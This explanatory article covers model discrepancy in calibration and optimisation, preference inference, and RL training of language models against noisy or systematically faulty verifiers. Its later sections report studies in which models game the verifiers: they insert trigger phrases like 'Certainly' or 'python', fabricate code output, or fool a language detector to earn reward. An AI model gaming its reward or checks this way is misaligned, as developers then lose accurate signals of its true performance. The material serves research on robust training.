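Someone who used readings only from the first period to predict when the object would be hottest would wait more than twice as long as they should. With readings from both sides of the peak, the predicted time is still seven standard deviations too late, but the object is then only 0.1 degrees cooler than at its peak. For finding an optimum, having data on both sides of it matters more than having the right model parameters.

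### Observation = simulator + discrepancy + noise

The usual way to admit that a model is wrong comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). They write each observation as

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the simulator, θ its unknown parameters, δ the discrepancy between the simulator and reality, and ε fresh noise. With the simulator as the proxy, δ is the proxy error with its sign reversed. Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over whole curves in which nearby inputs have similar values. The data then determine which curves remain plausible.

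A cruder treatment counts model error as extra noise. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, calls this kind of treatment implicit, and weather forecasters use it routinely. It makes the margins reflect the uncertainty better but doesn't necessarily correct the estimate. If the owner of the first machine doubled the assumed noise at every speed, the least-squares price would still be 8.33, with a margin twice as wide.

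Adding a discrepancy term improves the friction example in one respect. O'Hagan shows that predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, become accurate and improve with more readings. The estimate of β becomes much vaguer, which is better than false confidence, but it still misses the true value of 0.65, and more readings do not make it more precise.

Any value of β can fit the data perfectly, because the discrepancy makes up the difference from the real machine's output. At an effort of 4, the real machine delivers 2.17. If β is 0.65, the simulator gives 2.6 and the discrepancy is −0.43. If β is 0.5, the simulator gives 2 and the discrepancy is 0.17. The discrepancy can make up the difference at every other effort too, so even unlimited exact readings determine only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy.

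Averages show what would settle the matter. Between efforts of 0 and 4, the average effort is 2 and the machine's average work is 1.149. If c is the average discrepancy over that range, then

1.149 = 2β + c, so β = (1.149 − c)/2

More readings make the figure of 1.149 more precise but provide no information about c. Assuming that the simulator is right on average (c = 0) gives β = 0.57, but the correct answer requires c = −0.151. Every error of 0.1 in c moves β by 0.05, however much data there is.

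Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, prove a general version of this. They split the discrepancy into a part due to the simulator's simplifications and a part due to wrong parameter values, and show that the parameters can be identified if someone specifies the average of the first part beforehand. If that average is unknown, different parameter values fit the data equally well. In an experiment with a falling ball, they choose a positive constant for the average because they know that air resistance slows the ball. When no such knowledge is available, they suggest zero as a default, which would give the wrong answer in the friction example.

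Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan supplied the missing knowledge as constraints on the discrepancy, requiring it to be zero at zero effort, start out flat and then slope downwards, as anyone who understood friction would expect. They recovered the true β only with this kind of realistic assumption. Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019) state in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* that the standard method is guaranteed to converge to the true parameters only if there is no discrepancy, or if the discrepancy averages zero over the inputs and is independent of the parameters. A model with a missing mechanism will rarely meet either condition.

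As a rule of thumb, Wilkinson and Lanyon suggest that a discrepancy term can correct predictions, but that inferences about parameters are much harder to correct. This difficulty matters less to an optimiser if the optimum lies among inputs with plenty of good data, because the optimiser needs only the sum of the simulator output and the discrepancy there, not their separate values.

### Beyond the range of the data

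The split matters once the optimiser leaves that range. Far from any data, a Gaussian process with mean zero returns to zero, leaving only the uncorrected simulator's prediction. With β at 0.57, the friction model predicts work of about 11.5 at an effort of 20, but the real machine delivers 6.5. The true β gives an even worse prediction of 13. Good extrapolation therefore requires both the parameters and some knowledge of how the discrepancy continues, and O'Hagan considers the second requirement "seriously challenging".

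Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, report progress on the first. They extend the 2022 method to allow for discrepancies that depend on the parameters in a curved way. In their simplest test, the true parameter is 2.5, the permitted range is 1.5 to 3.5, and they repeat each simulation 50 times. The typical (root-mean-square) errors of three methods were:

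| Method | 11 observations | 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 2022 method | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2026 method | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Kennedy and O'Hagan estimates were hardly better than random guesses within the permitted range, which would give a typical error of 0.58, and more than five times as much data did not improve them. The 2026 method also stayed closer to the true curve outside the range of the data than a plain best fit. Li and Xiong report a similar success in predicting how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data.

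The improvement is real, but it came from an assumption as well as from the observations. Both newer methods assumed that the average discrepancy was zero, and in this test it is exactly zero. The friction example, where the average is −0.151, shows what can happen when that assumption is false.

### Cheap data, good data and both

Engineers often have many runs of a biased simulation and a few measurements of the real thing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision Analysis Framework for High-fidelity and Low-fidelity Systems*, compared how much each source helps to find an optimum. Their test problem was to minimise a bowl-shaped function of two settings. The true minimum is at (−0.8, 0.4), but the biased simulation puts it at (−0.6, 0.2). They took 200 noiseless values from the simulation and 50 slightly noisy ones from the true function. To estimate the uncertainty in the optimum,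 they drew many plausible surfaces from each fitted model and recorded where each surface was lowest.

| Data used | Median optimum | Standard deviation of each setting | Distance of median from true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | (−0.60, 0.20) | about 0.035 | 0.28 |
| True function only | (−0.77, 0.47) | 0.63 and 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Both | (−0.71, 0.35) | 0.17 and 0.19 | 0.11 |

The low-fidelity model alone gave a precise but wrong answer, and another 200 runs would have made it more precise without correcting the error. Combining the model with the 50 good measurements corrected about 60% of the displacement. The combined median was a little further from the truth than the median from the good measurements alone, so in this run the combined method's advantage was its smaller spread. Over 50 repetitions with new data, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined method had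 low and stable errors, while the good measurements alone gave very unstable results.

Much of that instability came from the flexible model rather than from the measurements. Someone who knew the true function was quadratic could have fitted a quadratic to the same 50 measurements and found the minimum to within about 0.01. Knowing the form of the mechanism would have helped far more than the 200 runs.

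Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to the warping of plastic boxes made by injection moulding. They had 57 simulation runs and 81 physical trials, three at each of 27 settings. Their model multiplies the simulation's output by an estimated factor before adding the discrepancy. A factor of 1 would mean the simulation had the right scale. The estimates for the box's four walls were −0.01, −0.09, 0.29 and 0.22. The simulation was nearly useless for predicting real warping on the first two walls, so the predictions there depended almost entirely on the physical trials, and more simulation runs would have added little.

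### When the optimiser chooses its own data

An optimiser that decides what to measure next can settle on a wrong answer even if its model is flexible enough to represent the right one. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated an automated laboratory that searches a space of five settings. After each round, it refits a Gaussian process to all its results and uses it to choose ten new experiments. In five runs, the model's prediction error on held-out points fell and settled at 0.06 to 0.07 after about 15 rounds, on a scale where the best possible result is 1. In the run they examined, the point the model ranked highest was still not the true optimum. This is weak evidence by itself, because a search over a finite list of points will seldom hit the exact optimum, and they do not report how much worse the chosen point was.

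Their follow-up experiment is more informative. The space contains a broad region A, where results average 0.67, and a narrow, remote region B, where they average 0.73. In 19 of 20 runs the search ended with the model ranking A above B and without having found any other region better than A. Zhang, Ren and colleagues gave each of these 19 models a few extra exact results and refitted it:

| Extra results | Rankings corrected with random locations | Rankings corrected with locations near B |
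|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

Each world also had a twin with the same 332 past results, but where A was truly better than B. No analysis of those results could have distinguished a world from its twin. Extra results near B did distinguish them, and never overturned the correct ranking of A above B in the twin.

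This is a gap in the data rather than a missing mechanism. The model could represent region B once it had results from there, and enough random experiments would eventually have reached it. By contrast, no readings from any speed can make px − x²/2 match the first machine. A stable prediction error does not reveal either fault. Unlike a real laboratory, the experimenters also knew in advance which two regions to compare.

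Zhang, Ren and colleagues found the same pattern when the training signal was wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on school maths problems, and multiplied the final answers in the training data by 1.25 whenever a question involved percentages, ratios or fractions. The training loss (the quantity that training minimises) fell from 0.24 to 0.007 and levelled off. Accuracy on those questions fell from 67% to about 6%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 77% to about 70%.

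Constant offsets are not always harmless. In another test, they subtracted 1 from the reward at every step while training a simulated hopping robot, and its true performance fell by 30% to 42%. This is probably because an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a policy that keeps it upright for longer incurs a larger total penalty.

### Inferring what people want

The same difficulty arises in inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, as some proposed AI systems would do. Here the simulator is a theory of how people act on what they want, and the discrepancy is their systematic mistakes.

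Suppose someone values an evening walk 1 unit more than an evening of television, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, but habit biases their choice towards television by 2 units. They will walk on 27% of evenings. An observer who assumes that people make only random mistakes will conclude that the person values television 1 unit more than walking, and data from a thousand more evenings will make the observer more confident. An assistant that relied on this conclusion would remove the walks from the person's diary. An observer who allows for a habit of 2 units will correctly conclude that the person prefers walking by 1 unit, and one who assumes a habit of 5 units will conclude that they prefer it by 4. All three sets of assumptions predict the 27% equally well, so observing more evenings cannot show which is right.

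Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the general argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018). In the "easy" problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation, and we need to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. More data would add nothing to the table, but someone would still have to specify which behaviour is a mistake. A system that only needs to match human performance can avoid this question by doing what it predicts the person would do. To do better than the person, it needs a model of their errors, and predictive accuracy cannot distinguish between models that predict the same behaviour.

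In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that in the worst case a small bias in behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an observer wants to learn how much weight w someone gives to a feature that differs by only 0.01 between two otherwise equal options, so that the log-odds of their choice are 0.01w. If the observer's model omits a habit that adds 0.1 to the log-odds, the estimate of w shifts by 10, even though the habit changes how often the person chooses each option by at most 2.5 percentage points.

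Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the assumed model's log-likelihood is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, then the error in the inferred reward is bounded linearly by the error in the model of the person. The reason resembles the displacement formula for a proxy's peak. Let c be the minimum curvature and θ* the true reward parameters. The estimate θ̂ is at the top of the log-likelihood, where the slope is zero, so

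|θ̂ − θ*| ≤ |slope of the average log-likelihood at θ*| / c

With a correct model of the person and enough data, the slope at θ* is zero. A slightly wrong model makes the slope slightly nonzero, and strong curvature keeps the resulting optimum close to θ*.

In practice this requires choices that respond clearly to the preferences. Curvature is low when the options hardly differ in the relevant feature, as in the example with w. It is also low when a person almost always chooses the same way, because their choices then barely distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. The model of the person's errors must also be nearly right in the situations the observer sees. The evening walker's choices are informative enough, but ignoring a habit of 2 units is a large error that reverses the inferred preference.

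## Language models trained with randomly wrong verifiers

Most open reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier typically compares each answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. Verifiers' error rates vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 maths problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

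If a verifier's mistakes are random, they are independent from one answer to the next. Training uses a very large number of verdicts, so the errors should average out, as they do over repeated readings of a noisy gauge.

### Sample, mark, compare, adjust

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
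2. The verifier marks each answer 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected).
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If all eight marks are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

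### The threshold at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to this procedure. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is known as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

Suppose a right answer has true value f = 1 and a wrong one has f = 0. The average mark is then FPR + J·f. If J is positive, this is an increasing linear function of the true value, so right answers get higher marks on average than wrong ones. If J is negative, wrong answers get the higher average mark.

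To find the speed of learning, let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. The verifier accepts a share q = TPR − Jp of all answers, so the marks have standard deviation s = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage of a right answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/s.

Now write p as 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a number that training adjusts. A wrong answer moves z by its advantage times 1 − p, and a right answer moves it by its advantage times −p. Averaged over the model's answers, the movement is −p(1 − p)·J/s. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so with step size η

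change in p per step = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the share of wrong answers falls when J is above zero, stays constant when J is zero and grows when J is below zero.

Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J = 0.5. Of all answers, 14% are right and accepted, while 16% are wrong and accepted. Most accepted answers are wrong, but the model still improves because a right answer is more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 0.5/0.458 = 1.09. With a perfect verifier it would be 1/0.4 = 2.5, so learning starts at a bit under half speed.

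Rad and colleagues describe this as a change of "rate, not fate". As long as J is positive, noisy training reaches the same end as clean training and takes about 1/J times as long, which here means twice as long. Applying their formula to the example shows that this is right at first but too optimistic later:

| Accuracy reached, starting from 20% | Training time, as a multiple of the time with a perfect verifier |
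|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 14 |

The cause is the division by s. When a model is nearly always right, a perfect verifier gives nearly identical marks, so s is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the effect of the few remaining mistakes. A verifier that rejects 30% of right answers keeps the marks varied to the end, which prevents this magnification. The share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, instead of 1/t². With J = 0.5 and only false positives, the multiple would settle at about 1.4.

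### What the result assumes

The main assumption is that the verifier's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. Egashira and colleagues point out that J does not capture systematic errors.

The model must also give a right answer sometimes. If p is exactly 1, the formula gives no change at any J. Rare success is also a problem in practice, because a model that solves a question once in a thousand tries will write no right answer in 99% of groups of eight, and random false positives will still shift it in random directions.

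The formula also assumes small steps and describes only the average movement, leaving out random variation between groups. It tracks a single question, so it does not directly predict accuracy on new ones. Taken literally, it implies that a perfect verifier brings accuracy to 100% on every question the model can sometimes solve, but accuracy on unseen problems does not behave this way.

### The coding experiment

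Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. During training, they ran each answer against the problem's tests and flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. They used correct verdicts to measure how many of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt. Each figure is an average over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 problems.

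| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The threshold matches the theory, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. However, the experiment doesn't establish the claim about the final outcome, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy run still below the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would have ended.

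The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because s differs. By the formula, a verifier that makes only false positives slows learning more than one with the same J that makes only false negatives, as long as the model is right less than half the time. Above half, the order reverses. This model was nearly always wrong, so the false positives should have slowed its learning more, and they did.

### How much noise training tolerates

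Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests it passed on 90 others. In their main experiment, they reversed all the marks in a group together, with a fixed probability each time. With up to 20% noise, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without noise. It was 2 points lower at 30% noise and dropped substantially at 40% and above. With 15% noise, the best share of problems solved outright was 81.6%, compared with 81.4% without noise.

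These results are encouraging, but the test was small. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 points, and Plesner and colleagues decline to name a general threshold.

Reversing a whole group is also a mild form of noise. It negates every advantage in the group, so the comparisons within a group are either all right or all backwards. With reversal probability r, the average advantage is (1 − 2r) times the clean one, so 20% noise leaves 60% of the signal. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped the marks of individual answers, which scrambles the order within a group, 10% noise lowered the best score by nearly 4 points, though they had only two runs of that kind with this model. It also helped that they never corrupted a penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the model could learn to format its answers even at 50% noise.

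Gupta and Joshi cite a test with far more noise. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the 500 maths problems when the marks were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that J alone determines the direction of learning.

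Qwen models can also improve when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same maths problems from random rewards, against 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, but the Qwen model may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model, some of the apparent tolerance of noise may come from the model and the benchmark rather than from averaging.

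### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The "backward" correction replaces each mark by

(mark − FPR) / J

With the verifier from the example, an accepted answer now counts 1.6 and a rejected one −0.4. Right answers average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they should. But dividing by J also multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is 4 here and would be 100 at J = 0.1.

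The "forward" correction reweights the updates so that their average direction matches the one clean marks would give. It needs only the false-negative rate, and Cai and colleagues found it more stable under heavy noise. They estimate that rate during training through appeals, in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. An appeal would, for example, reverse the rejection of 12/36 by a checker that expected 1/3.

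Both corrections have to be applied after the group comparison. The comparison subtracts the average mark and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any earlier shift or rescaling of the marks. Correcting the marks adds no information about individual answers, but it can restore the strength of the signal relative to other terms in the training objective and rebalance questions whose error rates differ.

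In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% under artificial false negatives, but with real verifiers it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data. Correcting for those rates gained up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in coding.

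### Does more computing close the gap?

El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that "rate, not fate" does not hold with a KL penalty, because noise then lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts. Training settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty, which holds the model near its original state. Noise weakens the reward signal, so the model settles closer to where it started. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion about KL penalties, but set the penalty to zero in their experiment.

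The accuracy lost to verifier errors depends on the strength of the penalty. Under the formula that El Mansouri and colleagues derive, a model that starts at 20% accuracy with a penalty strength of 1 ends at 68% with a perfect verifier and at 41% with the verifier from the example. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the model ends above 99.9% with either verifier.

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more compute can make up for a noisy verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using 8, 16 or 32 answers per question and verifiers with false-positive and false-negative rates from 0 to 50%. More answers improved accuracy at every noise level, but the gap between good and bad verifiers remained. In the equation they fitted for the larger model, setting both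 error rates to 40% lowers accuracy by 18 points, while doubling the number of answers raises it by only 3.4.

That equation cannot show whether the gap closes, because it adds the effect of extra answers to the effect of the errors, which makes the gap equally wide at any number of answers. In a separate set of runs with equal error rates, the larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 answers per question than with no errors and 4 answers. More computing can therefore compensate for noise, though the noisy run used 16 times as many answers per question.

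More importantly, the extra compute here went into writing more answers per question, whereas training time in the theory is the number of steps. Every run went through the data once, so more answers made each step more accurate but didn't add steps. In the formula, the average movement per step does not depend on the size of the group. With 40% errors in both directions, J is 0.2, so the theory predicts that learning needs about five times as many steps and that there will be a gap after equal numbers of steps.

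Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off well before the end at every noise level. This counts against the theory, because extra steps would not have helped if accuracy had stopped rising. Their KL penalty of 0.01 looks too weak to explain the plateau, but their constant step size might explain it, since noise and a fixed step size leave a residual error in ordinary gradient methods too. Alternatively, the improvement may have continued too slowly to notice, because a curve that falls as 1/t looks flat over a short run. Much longer runs with shrinking step sizes would distinguish these explanations, but neither Rad and colleagues nor Mitsuhashi and colleagues report any.

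Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, and that any increase in false negatives lowers accuracy. But their equation for the larger model predicts that, without false positives, accuracy rises with false negatives until they reach 27%. Which error does more harm also depends on the model. At an error rate of 50%, false negatives leave the larger model's accuracy about 2 points lower than false positives do, while for the smaller model false positives are worse by about 4 points. The larger model was right more than half the time and the smaller one mostly about half or less, so this roughly fits the crossover in the theory, but with a single run per setting it could easily be chance.

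### Errors in the answer key

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges the idea that this kind of training is robust to wrong answer keys. Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong keys came within 5 points of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those "wrong" keys and found that 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had rejected a correct answer written in an equivalent form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data because its answers were correct.

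Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on what remained scored 9.0 points lower than the same model trained on clean data on the 500 maths problems, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on contest problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When only a tenth of the answer keys were wrong, the average loss was 1.5 points. The forward correction from Cai and colleagues did not help consistently at 50% noise, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

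This discredits the claim about training on nothing but wrong keys. It does not contradict Rad and colleagues or Plesner and colleagues, because they drew their errors afresh, whereas a wrong key makes the verifier reject every right answer and accept the same wrong one each time the question comes up. Suppose the model answers such a question correctly half the time and gives the key's answer 20% of the time. TPR is then zero and FPR is 0.2/0.5 = 40%, so J is −0.4 on that question and the theory predicts unlearning. If half the keys were wrong in this way and the rest right, the overall TPR would be 50% and the overall FPR 20%, giving a J of 0.3. That looks safe, although half of the questions train the model towards the wrong answer. A correction based on overall rates misses this for the same reason.

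The wrong keys were also easy to learn because they came from the same model's mistakes, which it already tended to make. Training on them yielded 149% more reward on average than clean training. Keys made of random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Hardly any answer matches such a key, so J is almost zero and the simple theory predicts no change. Accuracy may have fallen because, when one answer in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is almost 4 and the model takes a large step towards a wrong answer.

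Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version than when trained on the original.

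## Language models trained with systematically wrong verifiers

An error in an answer key misleads a model on only one question. Some verifiers make the same mistake on every question, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain phrase. A model that learns the phrase can then earn full marks on every question. Three studies from 2026 trained models against verifiers with repeatable errors and measured true performance alongside the reward. One found near-total collapse, another found almost no harm, and the third found that the outcome depended on the verifier.

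### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always work out the right answer. This let them plant one kind of error at a time in the verifier and still track true accuracy. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new questions:

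| Verifier used in training | Qwen: answers right | OLMo: answers right |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
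| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a displayed formula, the models first stopped writing such formulas and then improved as usual. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost nothing earned a reward at first, but Qwen soon switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. However, a model could not get round a verifier that rejected every answer on some topic, because it would get no useful signal there.

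Systematic false positives did lasting damage. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier accepted nearly every answer by about step 50. All four answers to a question then usually got the same mark, and learning stalled. "Certainly" led to a similar plateau, because the models opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up its output because they couldn't run it.

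These patterns recurred across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a 250-step run of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The percentages partly depend on how words are sampled from the models. Untrained Qwen gets 53.3% right when sampling favours its most likely words more strongly, so much of the gain from 20.6% comes from doing more reliably what it could already do.

### Conditional advantage

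To explain why one word causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. They mark a sample of the model's answers with the true verifier, compute each answer's advantage within its group, and average over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

Suppose one of four answers is right, with a true advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has a true advantage of −0.58. C is 0.58 for a phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 for a phrase that appears only in two wrong answers. A positive C means the phrase tends to accompany correct answers.

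They computed C for common three-word phrases in the untrained OLMo model's answers. They then trained one model for each of 51 phrases, with a verifier that accepted anything containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
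| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive value spreads along with correct arithmetic, whether or not it is common at first. Once every answer contains it, the marks no longer vary and accuracy levels off. With a negative value, the outcome depends on how common the phrase is at first. "Let me verify" was rare enough for correct answers to spread first, and the model ended up about as good as with a correct verifier. "Reason step by" was more common and took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without answering the question.

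Training reinforces an accepted behaviour each time the model produces it, so behaviours that are common at the start have an advantage. But starting frequency doesn't explain everything. Only about 16% of OLMo's answers were correct at the start, and "reason step by" was slightly rarer still, yet the phrase overtook correct answers, probably because a stock phrase is easier to learn than arithmetic. The evidence is also limited, since each phrase had a single run of at most 300 steps and 18 of the 51 runs hit a time limit before finishing.

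The J threshold for random errors would not have predicted the collapse. A verifier that accepts every right answer has a true-positive rate of 1, so its J can never be negative. For "reason step by", J was at least 0.84 at the start, because at most about 15% of wrong answers contained the phrase. But the model then learned to produce the wrong answers that always passed.

### A smaller error that did more harm

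Egashira and colleagues also cut the tolerance range in half, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This one-sided verifier made strictly fewer mistakes than the two-sided one but did more harm, especially to OLMo.

They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. A model whose arithmetic is slightly unreliable is most likely to be accepted if it aims for the middle, which is 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, there is half as much room for false positives, but the best target moves away from the right answer to 105.

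### Occasional use of the true verifier

A developer might be able to use a true verifier for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and the true one. When they used the true verifier on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the true verifier on every second step.

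In most cases the models kept writing the trigger phrase even when alternating between the two verifiers worked, but they also learned to do the arithmetic correctly. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and so provided no training signal, which meant all further learning came from the steps with the true verifier.

How the true marks enter the reward can matter more than how many there are. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic questions, each with a classmate's suggested answer that was right 30% of the time. Half the proxy reward came from a reward model, and half rewarded agreement with the classmate. When trained on this proxy alone, the Qwen model copied the suggestion 99.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%.

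Wang then checked a random 5% of answers and replaced their proxy rewards with true marks. Accuracy still ended at 32%, and checking 20% raised it only to 45%. To see why, let ρ be the share of answers checked, and suppose the classmate is wrong. Copying gains half a point when the answer isn't checked, an average of (1 − ρ)/2. A right answer gains a full point when it is checked, an average of ρ. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the right answer earns a higher average reward only when ρ is above one third.

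The alternative is to weight each check by its rarity. With g as the proxy reward and f as the true mark, the reward becomes

g + (f − g)/ρ if someone checks the answer, and g otherwise

The corrected reward averages g + (f − g) = f, the true reward, whatever the proxy's bias. For example, a copied wrong answer with a proxy reward of 0.9 receives 0.9 the 95% of the time it isn't checked and −17.1 the 5% of the time it is, which averages to zero. The correction turns a structural error into noise that varies each time, which training can average out. With 5% of answers checked, this method reached 96.5% accuracy and variants of it reached 97.5% to 98.2%, while checking every answer gave 98.2%. The runs checked about 1,300 of 25,600 answers, although most of the methods also needed 4,096 true marks beforehand to train the reward model. Wang ran three seeds of each method, on one small model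 with one planted bias.

### Weak tests for coding tasks

Planted errors may be easier to exploit than the errors of verifiers in actual use. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred tests per problem. A wrong program that passes the original tests passes them every time, so these false positives do not average out.

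Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems for 400 steps. In one arm the reward came from the original tests, and in the other it came from the extra tests. The arms were otherwise identical, with five seeds each. Zhang scored both arms on 292 other problems, always with the stronger tests.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the held-out problems, the model trained on strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on weak tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

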